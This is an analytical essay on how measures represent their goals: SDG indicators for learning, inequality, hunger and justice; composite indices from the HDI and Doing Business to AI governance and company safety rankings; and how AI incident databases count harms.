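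The tiers may be slow to reflect the loss, because most countries held these surveys only once every few years and their old results remain in the global database. A country that last held one in 2023 would not normally have a newer figure by 2026, so nobody can tell from the database alone whether its next survey is still to come or will never take place.

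## Four development targets and the measures that stand for them

Sakiko Fukuda-Parr and Desmond McNeill edited *Knowledge and Politics in Setting and Measuring the SDGs* (2019), a set of studies on how the Sustainable Development Goals came to have indicators that cover only part of what their targets promise. They conclude that many goals lost ambition when diplomats and statisticians chose the targets and indicators. In some cases, nobody could define a good measure. In others, the choice of indicator continued a political argument and served to "reorient or pervert" the goal. More money for surveys might help in the first case but would do little in the second.

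### Learning

Target 4.1 calls for all girls and boys to "complete free, equitable and quality primary and secondary education" with "relevant and effective learning outcomes" by 2030. The Millennium Development Goals had measured schooling by enrolment in primary school, the share of pupils who reached its last grade, and literacy among people aged 15 to 24. Enrolment has poor construct validity as a measure of education, because a child who spends six years in school without learning to read counts as much as one who does learn.

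The new indicator, 4.1.1, is the share of children and young people who reach at least a minimum level of proficiency in reading and mathematics. It has separate figures for grades 2 and 3, the end of primary school, and the end of lower secondary school. This is much closer to what parents want from a school, but according to the World Bank's *Indicator*, there was no agreed global definition of minimum proficiency until August 2018. Until then, the UNESCO Institute for Statistics used each test's own minimum level.

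Social Watch's *SDG indicators* criticized the expert group for dropping the "old and insufficient but existing" enrolment measures before it had enough data to replace them. At the end of 2017, the new indicator still had no established method for grades 2 and 3, and its other two parts had too little data.

Countries kept counting their pupils. Education has 32 further "thematic" indicators, but NORRAG, a network on education policy, points out that only the 11 global ones feed into the UN's annual reports on the goals. Enrolment therefore received less attention, which made the new indicator harder to interpret. Suppose a district has 100 children. 60 of them attend school, and 30 of those can read, so a test given in schools yields a proficiency rate of 50 per cent. A new school then opens, attendance rises to 90, and 40 of the pupils can read. The rate falls to 44 per cent although ten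 more children can read. Enrolment figures shown next to the test results would make the reason clear.

In October 2023 the expert group downgraded the part for grades 2 and 3 from Tier I to Tier II. The World Education Blog (2024) reports that data for this part covered only 20 per cent of countries and 16 per cent of the world's population, all from two regional tests, in Latin America and French-speaking Africa. For the later stages, the figures were 60 and 46 per cent. The Global Partnership for Education's *Statement on the downgrade of SDG 4.1.1a to a Tier 2 indicator* warned that the group might remove the early-grade part in 2025.

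Supporters trying to save the measure disagreed about how strict the rules for accepting a test should be, and some people warned against perfectionism (Edwards, 2024, *The fight to save the SDG indicator for foundational learners*). Looser rules would have brought in more countries quickly, but their results might not have been comparable. The rules remain demanding. *SDG 4.1.1 Minimum Proficiency Levels* (UNESCO Institute for Statistics and ACER, 2026) refers to seven criteria, the first of which covers construct validity.

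The expert group decided to keep existing indicators that had little data, including the early-grade measure, but its coverage is still poor. The UN Statistics Division's *Extended Report 2025* (2025) found that far fewer countries had results for grades 2 and 3 than for the later stages, and that coverage rose with national income. Data are therefore scarcest in the countries where children are probably most likely to leave school unable to read.

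The indicator also leaves out much of the target's wording. Unterhalter (2019) argues in *The Many Meanings of Quality Education* that the global indicators miss quality, free schooling and the deeper meanings of equality. The 2020 review added the share of children who complete each stage of school, which covers another part of the target. The literacy rate, dropped when the Millennium goals ended, returned in 2025 under a neighbouring target for adults and young people. There is still no global indicator of whether school is free, even though UNESCO already has data on how many years of free schooling each country's laws guarantee.

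### Inequality

Goal 10 is to reduce inequality within and among countries. Under its first target, countries should "progressively achieve and sustain income growth of the bottom 40 per cent" at a rate above the national average. The World Bank calculates the indicator, 10.1.1, from two household surveys taken about five years apart. It adjusts the figures for inflation and works out the yearly growth in average income or consumption for the poorest 40 per cent and for the whole population. The United Nations' *SDG indicator metadata* (2024) gives no figure for how much faster growth should be for the poorest 40 per cent.

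The indicator can improve while the richest people pull further ahead. Imagine a country of 100 people whose total income grows by a tenth in five years:

| Group | Income at start | Share at start | Income after five years | Share after five years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest 40 people | 180 | 18.0% | 216 | 19.6% | 3.7% |
| Middle 50 people | 500 | 50.0% | 494 | 44.9% | −0.2% |
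| Next 9 people | 170 | 17.0% | 190 | 17.3% | 2.2% |
| Richest person | 150 | 15.0% | 200 | 18.2% | 5.9% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 100% | 1,100 | 100% | 1.9% |

The incomes of the poorest 40 people grow almost twice as fast as the average, so the country meets the target. But the top one per cent's share of income also rises, from 15 to 18.2 per cent. The Palma ratio, which divides the income of the richest tenth by that of the poorest 40 per cent, rises from 1.78 to 1.81. The Gini index, calculated from these four groups, rises from 0.34 to 0.35. Most of the offsetting fall in income share is among the middle 50 people, and the official indicator does not show it separately.

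Even so, the poorest people in the example are 20 per cent better off, which is the main argument for the measure. The World Bank adopted "shared prosperity" as one of its two main goals in 2013 to shift attention from average income to the people with the least. The Gini index and the Palma ratio can improve in a recession that makes the rich poorer without helping the poor. The bottom-40 measure is also easy to explain. Rich households often refuse to take part in surveys, which makes survey estimates of top incomes unreliable, although the absence of these households distorts the national average too.

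Critics reply that a goal of reducing inequality should have a measure of inequality. A group of economists made this complaint in a letter to the UN and the World Bank in July 2023. They pointed out that in one in five countries with a positive trend in shared prosperity, inequality rose on other measures such as the Palma ratio (letter as given in The Wire, *200 Senior Economists Ask UN, World Bank to Act*, 2023). These countries included Mongolia, Chile and Vietnam. The measures seem to agree more often than not, but a fifth is a high rate of error for a goal's main indicator.

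Other data suggest a bigger problem. Social Europe's *Taking inequality seriously—and tackling it seriously* uses the World Inequality Database, which draws on tax records as well as surveys. In these data, the Palma ratio improved in only 12 per cent of countries between 2015 and 2019 and worsened in 53 per cent. Part of the contrast with the World Bank's results may come from the different sources and countries rather than the choice of measure.

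The bottom-40 measure entered the goals before the statisticians started work. Fukuda-Parr (2022), in *Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) and the Promise of a Transformative Agenda*, recounts that Britain and other rich countries opposed a separate goal on inequality because it would duplicate the one on poverty. They lost that argument, but the negotiators wrote the World Bank's measure into the target. Governments and campaigners later asked the expert group to use the Gini index or the Palma ratio, but by then it was too late. Fukuda-Parr (2019), in *Keeping Out Extreme Inequality from the SDG Agenda*, calls the insertion strategic, a way of turning a goal about inequality into one about including the poor. Motives are hard to prove, and some negotiators may have liked a measure that a large institution already produced, but the insertion changed the goal in the same way whatever their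 reasons.

Oxfam tried again during the 2025 review, proposing the Palma ratio as an additional indicator, with a target of 1, in its *2025 Comprehensive Review Proposal Submission Form*. Data existed for 139 countries with about 90 per cent of the world's population, well above the required 40 per cent, and came from surveys the World Bank already used. The argument for ignoring the middle half of the population was weaker. Oxfam claimed that this group's share of income hardly changes, but in its own table the group's average share rose by 1.17 percentage points after 1990, almost exactly as much as the share of the poorest 40 per cent.

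The expert group put the Palma ratio on a shortlist of 15 proposals for public consultation. It was not among the 11 changes that followed, and the group's report to the Statistical Commission gives no reason. According to the United Nations document, the bottom-40 indicator moved up to Tier I in the same year, and an indicator of how taxes and benefits affect inequality now has "Gini index" in its name.

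The World Bank itself has moved on from the bottom-40 measure. Its paper *The prosperity gap* proposed a replacement based on how far people's incomes fall short of a fixed standard. Development Finance International's *Saving SDG 10 campaign to enhance monitoring moves ahead* reports that the bank also agreed to track the number of countries with a Gini index of 0.4 or more, then 52.

### Hunger

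Under target 2.1, countries should end hunger and give everyone access to "safe, nutritious and sufficient food all year round". The first indicator, the prevalence of undernourishment, came from the Millennium goals. It is the share of people whose usual diet contains too little energy for an active and healthy life. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) estimates this share with a model, because few countries regularly record what individuals eat.

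The FAO first estimates how much food energy is available per person from figures on harvests, trade, stocks and waste. It then uses household surveys to estimate how unequally people share this food. Finally, it sets a minimum energy requirement based on the population's age, sex and height, assuming only light physical activity. The prevalence of undernourishment is the estimated share of people whose food energy falls below this minimum.

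The estimated share of people who are undernourished depends heavily on the estimate of inequality in consumption. Suppose people consume 2,800 kilocalories a day on average and the minimum is 1,800. If consumption follows a lognormal curve with a standard deviation of 30 per cent of the average, 8.7 per cent of people are undernourished. If the standard deviation is 25 per cent, the share is 4.7 per cent. In a country of 100 million people, a new survey that lowered the estimate from 30 to 25 per cent could remove four million people from the count even if nobody's diet had changed.

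Revisions like this have changed the recorded trend in world hunger. In 2009, after a rise in food prices and a financial crisis, the FAO announced that more than a billion people were hungry. Its figures at the time implied no lasting progress since 1990–92, when the number was about 850 million. In 2012 the FAO revised its method and added new data on population, body height and food losses. In the new series, the number fell from about 1 billion in 1990–92 to about 870 million in 2010–12, and the 2009 peak disappeared. The revision made the Millennium target of halving the share of hungry people look much closer.

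The FAO revised its estimates again in 2020, after it obtained newer survey data for China. Its estimate of how many people worldwide were undernourished in 2018 fell from more than 820 million to less than 700 million, though both versions showed hunger rising since the mid-2010s. The FAO had sound technical reasons for both revisions, and it recalculated earlier years so that each new series was consistent. But a government that compared the latest figure with one it had read five years earlier could easily mistake a change of method for a change in hunger.

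The model also misses some people who are poorly nourished. A labourer who carries bricks all day needs more food than the minimum for light activity, and a family with plenty of rice may still lack iron and vitamins. Because the food supply figures are national, the model cannot reliably show which people or districts go hungry.

From the start, the expert group also included a second measure that the FAO had already developed, the Food Insecurity Experience Scale. It consists of eight questions about the past year, such as whether a lack of money or other resources made people worry about food, skip meals or go a whole day without eating. The indicator is the share of people with moderate or severe food insecurity. Statisticians can use the scale to compare men with women or one region with another, which they cannot do with the model. The scale also comes closer to measuring the access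 to food promised in the target, since a country with enough food may have many people who cannot afford it.

The two measures give very different totals. IISD's *Amid Real but Unequal Progress, Breakthrough Still Possible* cites the UN's 2025 finding that one person in 11 experiences hunger, whereas more than a quarter of the world's people were moderately or severely food insecure on the scale in 2023. Both can be true, because people with moderate food insecurity may get enough energy by eating cheaper and worse food. Neither measures nutrition directly. In 2025 the Statistical Commission's reviewers proposed an indicator of dietary diversity under the neighbouring target on malnutrition, but it covers only young children and women aged 15 to 49.

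### Access to justice

Satterthwaite and Dhital (2019) point out in *Measuring Access to Justice* that the Millennium goals did not mention justice. Under target 16.3, countries should promote the rule of law and "ensure equal access to justice for all". The expert group first chose two indicators: the share of victims of violence in the past year who reported it to the authorities or another recognised body, and the share of prisoners who had not yet been sentenced.

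Both measures concern real injustices, since victims who distrust the police often stay silent and people may spend years in prison awaiting trial. But the share of prisoners who are unsentenced can fall even when their number does not. If 300 of 1,000 prisoners have no sentence, the share is 30 per cent. If the courts then jail another 200 convicted people, it falls to 25 per cent, although the same 300 are still waiting.

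The larger gap was civil justice. A tenant evicted illegally or a worker denied wages would not appear in either indicator, and such disputes are far more common than violent crime. Namati, an organisation that supports grassroots legal advocates, wanted to ask people who had faced an injustice whether they had tried to resolve it through any institution, including customary ones, and whether they felt the outcome was just. At a meeting in Bangkok, the British representative doubted that anyone could measure such perceptions, and others agreed. Namati replied that British researchers had pioneered such surveys in the 1990s, and that the World Justice Project already ran them in more than 100 countries.

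India objected to perception surveys more generally in 2016, according to Adams and colleagues. It said they lacked international standards and could be "overly subjective, imprecise and also prone to misuse". That worry was reasonable, because whether people consider an outcome fair depends on what they expected and whether they won.

In March 2020 the Statistical Commission added a third indicator, 16.3.3, that largely avoids this objection. PRIO's *The SDGs, access to civil justice, and legal technology* explains that it measures the share of people with a dispute in the past two years who used a formal or informal mechanism to resolve it. As in a victim survey, interviewers ask what people did, not how they felt about the result. But a tenant who takes a dispute to the local court counts as having access to justice even if that court always sides with landlords. Governments also have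 to run a suitable survey, and OECD's *Improving the monitoring of SDG 16.3.3* discusses the difficulties countries have had in reporting.

### Why some gaps closed and others did not

Fukuda-Parr's claim that "across the board, indicators weakened the target or perverted its intent" is too sweeping. Minimum proficiency is a more demanding measure of education than enrolment, and the food insecurity scale brought the hunger target closer to people's experience. The justice indicators did narrow their target, but the Statistical Commission later widened them.

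Lack of data cannot explain why justice got a broader measure and inequality did not. Oxfam could point to survey data from 139 countries for the Palma ratio, while supporters of the justice measure had data from about 100, collected by a private organisation.

The wording of the targets explains more. "Access to justice for all" plainly includes civil disputes, so an indicator for them brought the framework closer to the target's wording. Target 10.1 specifies the bottom 40 per cent, so defenders of its indicator could truthfully say that it measured what governments had agreed. In 2016 a large group of developing countries had insisted that indicators "should not re-interpret targets". That principle helped people who wanted indicators to cover a missing part of a target, but it also protected a target that was too narrow. A legislature that wrote one test score into a law on AI safety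 would constrain its statisticians in the same way.

Support from an international agency probably mattered as well. The FAO had designed the food insecurity scale and was ready to collect the data, and three agencies took responsibility for the justice measure. Oxfam proposed that the World Bank be responsible for the Palma ratio, but the form for the ratio does not name the bank as a supporter.

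The campaigners also asked for different things. The justice measure that succeeded no longer included a question about fair outcomes and committed no government to a particular result. Oxfam proposed a target Palma ratio of 1, which would have required many countries to redistribute a great deal of income. Proposing the ratio without a target might have met less resistance, though governments that dislike the subject could have opposed that too.

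The last comprehensive review is over, so the bottom-40 measure will remain the indicator for target 10.1 until the goals expire in 2030, unless governments make an exception.

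## Composite scores, from human development to AI governance

The Sustainable Development Goals have 234 indicators, and nobody can add them up to tell whether a country is better off than it was five years ago. A composite index makes that comparison possible by weighting several indicators and combining them into one score. Its designers have to decide how large a gain on one indicator makes up for a loss on another, and people who see only the score seldom learn what the designers decided.

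### Why a single number appeals

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services a country produces. Economists designed it to measure economic activity, but governments, investors and journalists also use it as a proxy for welfare. Simon Kuznets, who helped create national income accounting, warned that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred" from its income. GDP does not fall when a fraudster steals a pensioner's savings, because the money only changes hands. It also leaves out unpaid work, such as a daughter nursing her father at home.

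*Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, says governments keep relying on GDP partly because it is one simple, familiar figure. A minister can compare it with last quarter's or a neighbouring country's, and many laws and lending rules already refer to it. The group grants that growth has helped pay for hospitals and schools. But the world economy shrank in only two years between 1980 and 2025, so GDP alone would suggest almost unbroken progress. In Northern America, healthy life expectancy stopped rising in the early 2010s and began to fall before the COVID-19 pandemic, while GDP kept growing.

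### The Human Development Index

Mahbub ul Haq, a Pakistani economist, launched the Human Development Index (HDI) at the United Nations Development Programme in 1990. Amartya Sen, who helped to design it, later recalled that Haq wanted one number with "the same level of vulgarity" as national income but less blind to people's lives. The index combines health, education and income, each on a scale from 0 to 1. In the years before 2010, the formula was a simple average:

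HDI = (H + E + Y) / 3

- H = (life expectancy − 25) / (85 − 25)
- E = ⅔ × adult literacy rate + ⅓ × school enrolment rate
- Y = (ln income − ln 100) / (ln 40,000 − ln 100)

The logarithm (ln) makes an extra $100 count for more in a poor country than in a rich one. In 2010 the UN replaced the simple average with a geometric mean and changed the education measures. After some later adjustments, the formula is now:

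HDI = (H × E × Y)^⅓

- H = (life expectancy − 20) / (85 − 20)
- E = ½ × (adults' average years of schooling / 15 + years a child can expect / 18)
- Y = (ln income − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100)

In 2023, India had a life expectancy of 72.0 years, an average of 6.9 years of schooling, 13.0 expected years of schooling, and an income of $9,047 per person, adjusted for prices. These figures give H = 0.800, E = 0.591 and Y = 0.681, and an HDI of 0.685.

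A geometric mean penalises uneven results. A country with 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on the three scales scores 0.60 under the old formula and 0.55 under the new one. Higher income can still make up for lost years of life. If India's life expectancy fell by one year, an extra $836 of income per person, or about 9 per cent, would leave its score unchanged. The table compares this trade-off with those in three imaginary countries, using the new formula and its current scales.

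| Country | Income per person | Life expectancy | Extra income that offsets one lost year, old formula | Extra income that offsets one lost year, current formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very poor | $200 | 50 | $21 | $5 |
| Poor | $1,000 | 60 | $105 | $61 |
| India | $9,047 | 72 | $950 | $836 |
| Rich | $30,000 | 80 | $3,150 | $3,045 |

Martin Ravallion, then head of research at the World Bank, objected to these trade-offs in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, first issued in 2010. He calculated that the new formula valued an extra year of life at 51 cents in Zimbabwe and almost $9,000 in the richest countries. Zimbabwe's income was then barely above the bottom of the scale, so a tiny increase raised its income score by a large proportion. A poor country could therefore improve its HDI with only slight economic growth, even if its health service collapsed. Ravallion also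 thought the formula valued extra schooling far too highly compared with what schooling adds to earnings.

Jeni Klugman and colleagues, who worked on the index at the UN, replied that nobody should read these figures as the price of a life. Income is in the index as a proxy for everything people can do besides living long and being educated, and the HDI was never meant to measure welfare in dollars. That is a fair account of what the designers intended, but the HDI of a very poor country would still rise if people lost a year of life and gained $6 each. Ravallion accepted that any composite index must contain trade-offs, but pointed to another formula that would have avoided the most extreme ones.

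The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP now concedes that equal weights like those in the HDI, though transparent and easy to explain, are "essentially arbitrary".

### *Doing Business*

Few governments could raise their HDI quickly, because life expectancy and schooling change slowly. A country's place in the World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking was much easier to improve. The ranking scored how easy each country's rules made it to run a company, and its last edition, published in October 2019, covered 190 economies. The score was the unweighted average of ten areas, including construction permits, taxes and contract enforcement. For starting a business, the bank counted the procedures, days, fees and minimum capital that an imaginary standard company would need in the country's largest city, or in the two largest cities for the most populous countries.

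The answers came mostly from lawyers, accountants and other experts, who described what the rules required. Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett (2015) compared these official times with the times companies reported in the World Bank's own surveys. They found that the official times were a poor guide to companies' experience, since many firms got through the process faster than the rules implied and others much more slowly.

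Governments nevertheless competed for rank. In 2012 President Vladimir Putin ordered officials to raise Russia from 120th to 20th place by 2018, and the country reached 28th in the last edition. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi set a goal of reaching the top 50, and India climbed from 142nd to 63rd in five years. Some of the reforms behind this rise were substantial, such as a new insolvency law, but officials had good reason to concentrate on Delhi and Mumbai, the two cities the bank measured.

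A country's rank could also change without any change in its rules. Chile's rank fell under one president and recovered under the next, and researchers at the Center for Global Development found that changes in the bank's method explained almost all of this movement.

In August 2020 the bank suspended the ranking because it had found irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions. When it corrected the data, China dropped from 78th to 85th in the 2018 edition. In the 2020 edition, Saudi Arabia dropped from 62nd to 63rd, Azerbaijan rose from 34th to 28th, and the United Arab Emirates stayed 16th. The bank then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm reported that senior officials, including Kristalina Georgieva, then the bank's chief executive, had pressured staff to improve China's result while the bank was seeking its members' support for more capital. Georgieva denied it. By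 then she led the International Monetary Fund, whose board decided that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had played an improper role.

The bank ended *Doing Business* in September 2021. The bank itself had altered the figures, whereas Campbell's law would suggest cheating by the governments being assessed. Unlike the American statisticians who produce the cost-of-living index, the bank had a stake in the result, because the countries it ranked were its owners and it sold some of them advice on regulation. The rank was also easy to alter. Many countries had similar scores, so a difference of about one point out of 100 moved China seven places.

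The successor, *Business Ready*, first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It gives separate scores for a country's rules, its public services and how well both work in practice, and it surveys companies as well as experts. The bank publishes no overall ranking, so it no longer has an official rank to defend or adjust, though a newspaper could still average the scores and print its own ranking.

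### Separate indicators instead

Some economists prefer not to combine the indicators at all. In 2008 the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, asked Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi to lead a commission on the limits of GDP. Their 2009 report recommended a dashboard, a small set of indicators read side by side. They compared a composite index to a single dial in a car that shows the sum of its speed and remaining fuel, which would not help the driver.

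The UN's expert group, which includes Stiglitz, took up this idea after governments asked for a limited number of indicators to complement GDP. Its May 2026 report recommends 31: five for peace, human rights and respect for the planet, 14 for current well-being, six for equity and inclusion, and six for sustainability. They include healthy life expectancy, the murder rate, loneliness and the richest one per cent's share of wealth, and almost half come from the Sustainable Development Goals. The group wanted only outcomes, so it left out measures of things that help to produce well-being, such as research and innovation. A few such measures seem to remain, including the share of rural people who live within two kilometres of an all-season road.

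A dashboard cannot show whether a country is better off overall when both life expectancy and loneliness rise. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP therefore also wants a small number of headline scores, but its members could not agree on one. They describe one option that adjusts household income for inequality and another that also reduces it where health, the environment or other conditions fall short of a benchmark. In a simple version of the first, a country with an average income of $20,000 and a Gini index of 0.46, against a world median of 0.36, would score 20,000 × 0.54 / 0.64, or $16,875. The result depends on how much the designers dislike inequality, and Ravallion wanted them to make that sort of choice openly.

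The group asks governments to set up national dashboards by 2027 and use them when drawing up budgets, and it wants the UN to report on all countries every year. It concedes that earlier efforts had little political influence. In its view, those that lasted, such as the Dutch report to parliament on well-being, were part of ordinary government business, unlike the American social reports of the 1970s. Governments informally discussed the next steps in June 2026, according to the UN.

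### The Global Index on Responsible AI

The Global Index on Responsible AI scores 135 countries and jurisdictions out of 100 on how they govern AI. *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) sets out the second edition's five equally weighted dimensions: inclusion and diversity, ethics and sustainability, labour and skills, trust and safety, and the government's own use of AI. Within each dimension, government policy counts for 60 per cent and the work of civil society organisations for 10 per cent. The other 30 per cent comes from existing statistics on broader conditions, such as the rule of law and cybersecurity.

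A network of more than 160 researchers, reviewers and partners collected public evidence covering November 2023 to September 2025. They assessed 376 laws, strategies and guidelines and 828 government initiatives. They also looked for government uses of AI that pose an unacceptable risk to human rights, such as social scoring or discriminatory public services. One documented case reduces a country's score by 4 per cent, and four or more reduce it by 10 per cent.

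*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) ranks Norway first and Italy second. The average score is about 35, with 55 in richer countries and 27 in developing ones. Where a country had a policy on one of the index's subjects, the researchers found evidence of implementation in only 55 per cent of cases. Only 18 per cent of countries required the government to disclose its algorithmic systems, and 35 countries had at least one documented case of unacceptable use.

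The weights produce some odd trade-offs, as they do in the HDI. The table shows the effect of four changes, calculated from the published formula.

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| The highest share of low-carbon electricity instead of the lowest | +3.0 |
| Full marks for policy on AI safety and security instead of none | +3.0 |
| A broad voluntary guideline on AI and children's rights, where no policy existed | +1.6 |
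| One documented case of unacceptable government use, in a country that would otherwise score 35 | −1.4 |

Low-carbon electricity matters because data centres use a lot of power, but it is hard to see why a country's hydroelectric dams should count as much as its whole policy on AI safety. The last two rows are more worrying. A government with a score of 35 that starts using AI for social scoring falls to 33.6. If it then publishes the guideline, it rises to 35.2, even though the guideline is not binding and the social scoring continues. The index's designers added the penalty to keep high scores elsewhere from fully offsetting such abuses, but the penalty is too small to do that. They acknowledge that a country engaged in serious violations may still score relatively well.

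The penalty also applies only if somebody discovers the abuse. Canada, Germany and the Netherlands are among the 35 countries with documented cases, and all three have journalists and courts that can expose what officials do. A government that silences its critics may avoid the penalty, much as a police force can lower its recorded crime rate by recording fewer complaints.

Adeleke and colleagues tested how much the ranking depends on their choices. When they used other reasonable methods of the same general type, about a third of countries moved by more than ten places. China, in 42nd place, could have come anywhere from 40th to 72nd, and South Africa, in 77th, anywhere from 48th to 79th. The ranking changed most when they used a geometric mean, which the HDI adopted in 2010. They kept the ordinary average because responsible AI is a new field in which many countries still have zeros.

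Adeleke and colleagues state that the index does not assess whether the measures work, or how AI affects human rights and social conditions in practice. The main report also relies mostly on simple counts instead of the scores, on the grounds that it is clearer to say that 55 countries have a policy on AI and children's rights than to say that the average score for the subject is 28. The counts are clearer, and the choice to use them is a good argument for publishing the indicators separately.

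### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of countries. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The index's summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. "Existential safety" means preparing for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities and might escape control.

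The institute's staff collected public documents, news reports and test results up to 3 June 2026. They also sent the nine companies a questionnaire, which five answered. A panel of seven outside experts then graded each company in the domains they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is the average of the six domain grades, on a scale where an A is 4.0.

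| Company | Overall grade | Score | Current harms | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | D+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | B− |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D− | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | C− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | C− | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D− | F | D− |
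| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D− |

The letter grades exaggerate some small differences. The institute seems to round down, so Anthropic missed a B− by 0.04 points and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, although one sentence in the report gives OpenAI a C+. The experts' written comments are more informative than the grades. They criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also emphasised this finding.

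Meta ranks above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud although its grade for current harms is worse than theirs. One expert cited a jury's $375 million finding over children's safety on Meta's services. Meta ranks higher mainly because of its safety framework, risk assessments and governance. That ranking would be sensible if these practices reliably prevent harm, but the index contains no evidence on whether they do.

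Even the domain called "current harms" is only partly about harm. Four of its nine indicators are scores on benchmarks (standard tests of how a model behaves), and three concern watermarks, privacy and technical safeguards. The remaining two, both new in this edition, cover serious incidents and military use. If the experts had weighted all the indicators in each domain equally, a company's record on serious incidents would have made up about 1.9 per cent of its overall score, compared with 1.7 per cent for answering the institute's own questionnaire, an indicator under information sharing.

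The experts could give incidents more weight, and apparently did. They gave xAI a failing grade on current harms after reports that people had used its Grok model to create sexual images of children on a large scale. Expert judgment can correct for a poor set of indicators in this way, but outsiders cannot check how, because the institute keeps each expert's grades confidential.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its evidence on current harms probably understates them. It also cannot verify most of what companies disclose, and it often cannot tell whether a company has poor safety practices or says little about them. A company could therefore earn a better grade by publishing more, without becoming safer. Publishing more is still useful because outsiders can then check what the company does.

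### What a higher score would show about harm

A country that rises in the Global Index has probably adopted more policies, and a company that rises in the AI Safety Index has probably tested more, disclosed more or made firmer commitments. These changes may reduce harm, but harm and scores could also rise together. A country where millions of people use AI will have more victims of AI fraud than one where hardly anyone does, and its legislators will feel more pressure to act. If researchers compared the two countries in a single year, good governance would seem to be associated with more fraud.

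A better test would follow the same countries over time. Suppose 40 countries raised their scores over five years and 40 others did not, and researchers asked people in all 80 whether anyone had used AI to defraud them. If fraud grew more slowly in the first group, even after allowing for how many people used AI, governments would have some reason to treat the score as a sign of safety. The researchers would need to keep the survey results out of the score, because otherwise the score would be related to fraud simply because it included fraud.

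## Counting AI incidents

Researchers need a count of the harm from AI to know whether better governance reduces it. The main public attempts include the AI Incident Database and a monitor at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Both depend heavily on news reports, so they usually miss a fraud or an unfair rejection that no journalist hears about.

### From a news story to an incident

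Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database in 2018 as a spreadsheet. Anyone can now submit a report, which human editors review. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" affecting people, property or the environment, in which an AI system played an important part. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They do not investigate every claim, so the database is a record of allegations.

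The database also includes near misses, such as when a scammer clones a relative's voice but a bank employee stops the victim from sending money. It usually excludes cases where a robot detects its own fault and shuts down, because the safeguard worked as designed.

The editors distinguish reports from incidents, so a second newspaper story or a later lawsuit adds a report to the existing incident. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) puts the number of reports in the database by May 2026 at 6,173, or about four for each incident. The rules leave some decisions to the editors, who may list a campaign of fake videos as one incident and also list some of the videos separately. A simple total can therefore include the same harm twice.

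The OECD's monitor counts AI incidents mostly with software. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those on the same subject, which produces about 1,000 AI-related events. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one classifies the rest. An event is an incident if AI led to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment, and a hazard if AI could plausibly lead to such harm. The software then compares each new event with the ten most similar events already listed, and a model decides whether to merge them.

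| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Who classifies events | Human editors | Language models |
| Events that caused no harm | Only if harm nearly happened | Any event that could plausibly lead to harm, listed as a hazard |
| Later news about the same event | Added to the existing incident | Likely to become a new entry after four days |
| Size | Incident numbers up to 1618 by the end of July 2026 | About 18,700 incidents and hazards in early November 2026 |

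The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has a larger total partly because it defines hazards broadly. In late October 2026, it listed Poland's purchase of military drones as a hazard. Its incidents included an experiment in which an AI agent guided an injection into a mouse's brain, although nobody had reported any harm. Two entries from 30 October concern the theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to one, the hackers used AI to find weaknesses and hide the money, but according to the other, AI played no part in the hack. Software writes each summary from a few news articles, and the OECD does not check the facts.

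### What the rising totals show

Both counts have risen quickly. The AI Incident Database lists 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited in Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. The OECD's count rose from 92 reported incidents a month in 2022 to 324 a month in 2025.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes, such as child safety, cyberattacks and health. It finds that some themes take up a growing share of the coverage, some a shrinking share, and some a share that rises and falls. A theme's share can shrink even while its reported incidents increase. If a theme had 20 reported incidents a month in 2022 and 40 in 2025, its share would have fallen from 22 to 12 per cent.

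The totals could rise because AI is causing more harm, because journalists are paying more attention to it, or because the OECD has changed how it counts. In November 2024, partway through the period, the monitor switched from older machine-learning methods to language models. The OECD has been reclassifying earlier entries with the new method, which should make the years more comparable once it finishes.

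Totals for the AI Incident Database also depend on where its editors look. It added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, compared with 109 in the previous three months. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns against using such figures to measure how often harm occurs. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people, because Atherton chose to search its local news for older cases. The new incidents date back as far as 2020. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that totals for past years keep changing as the database grows.

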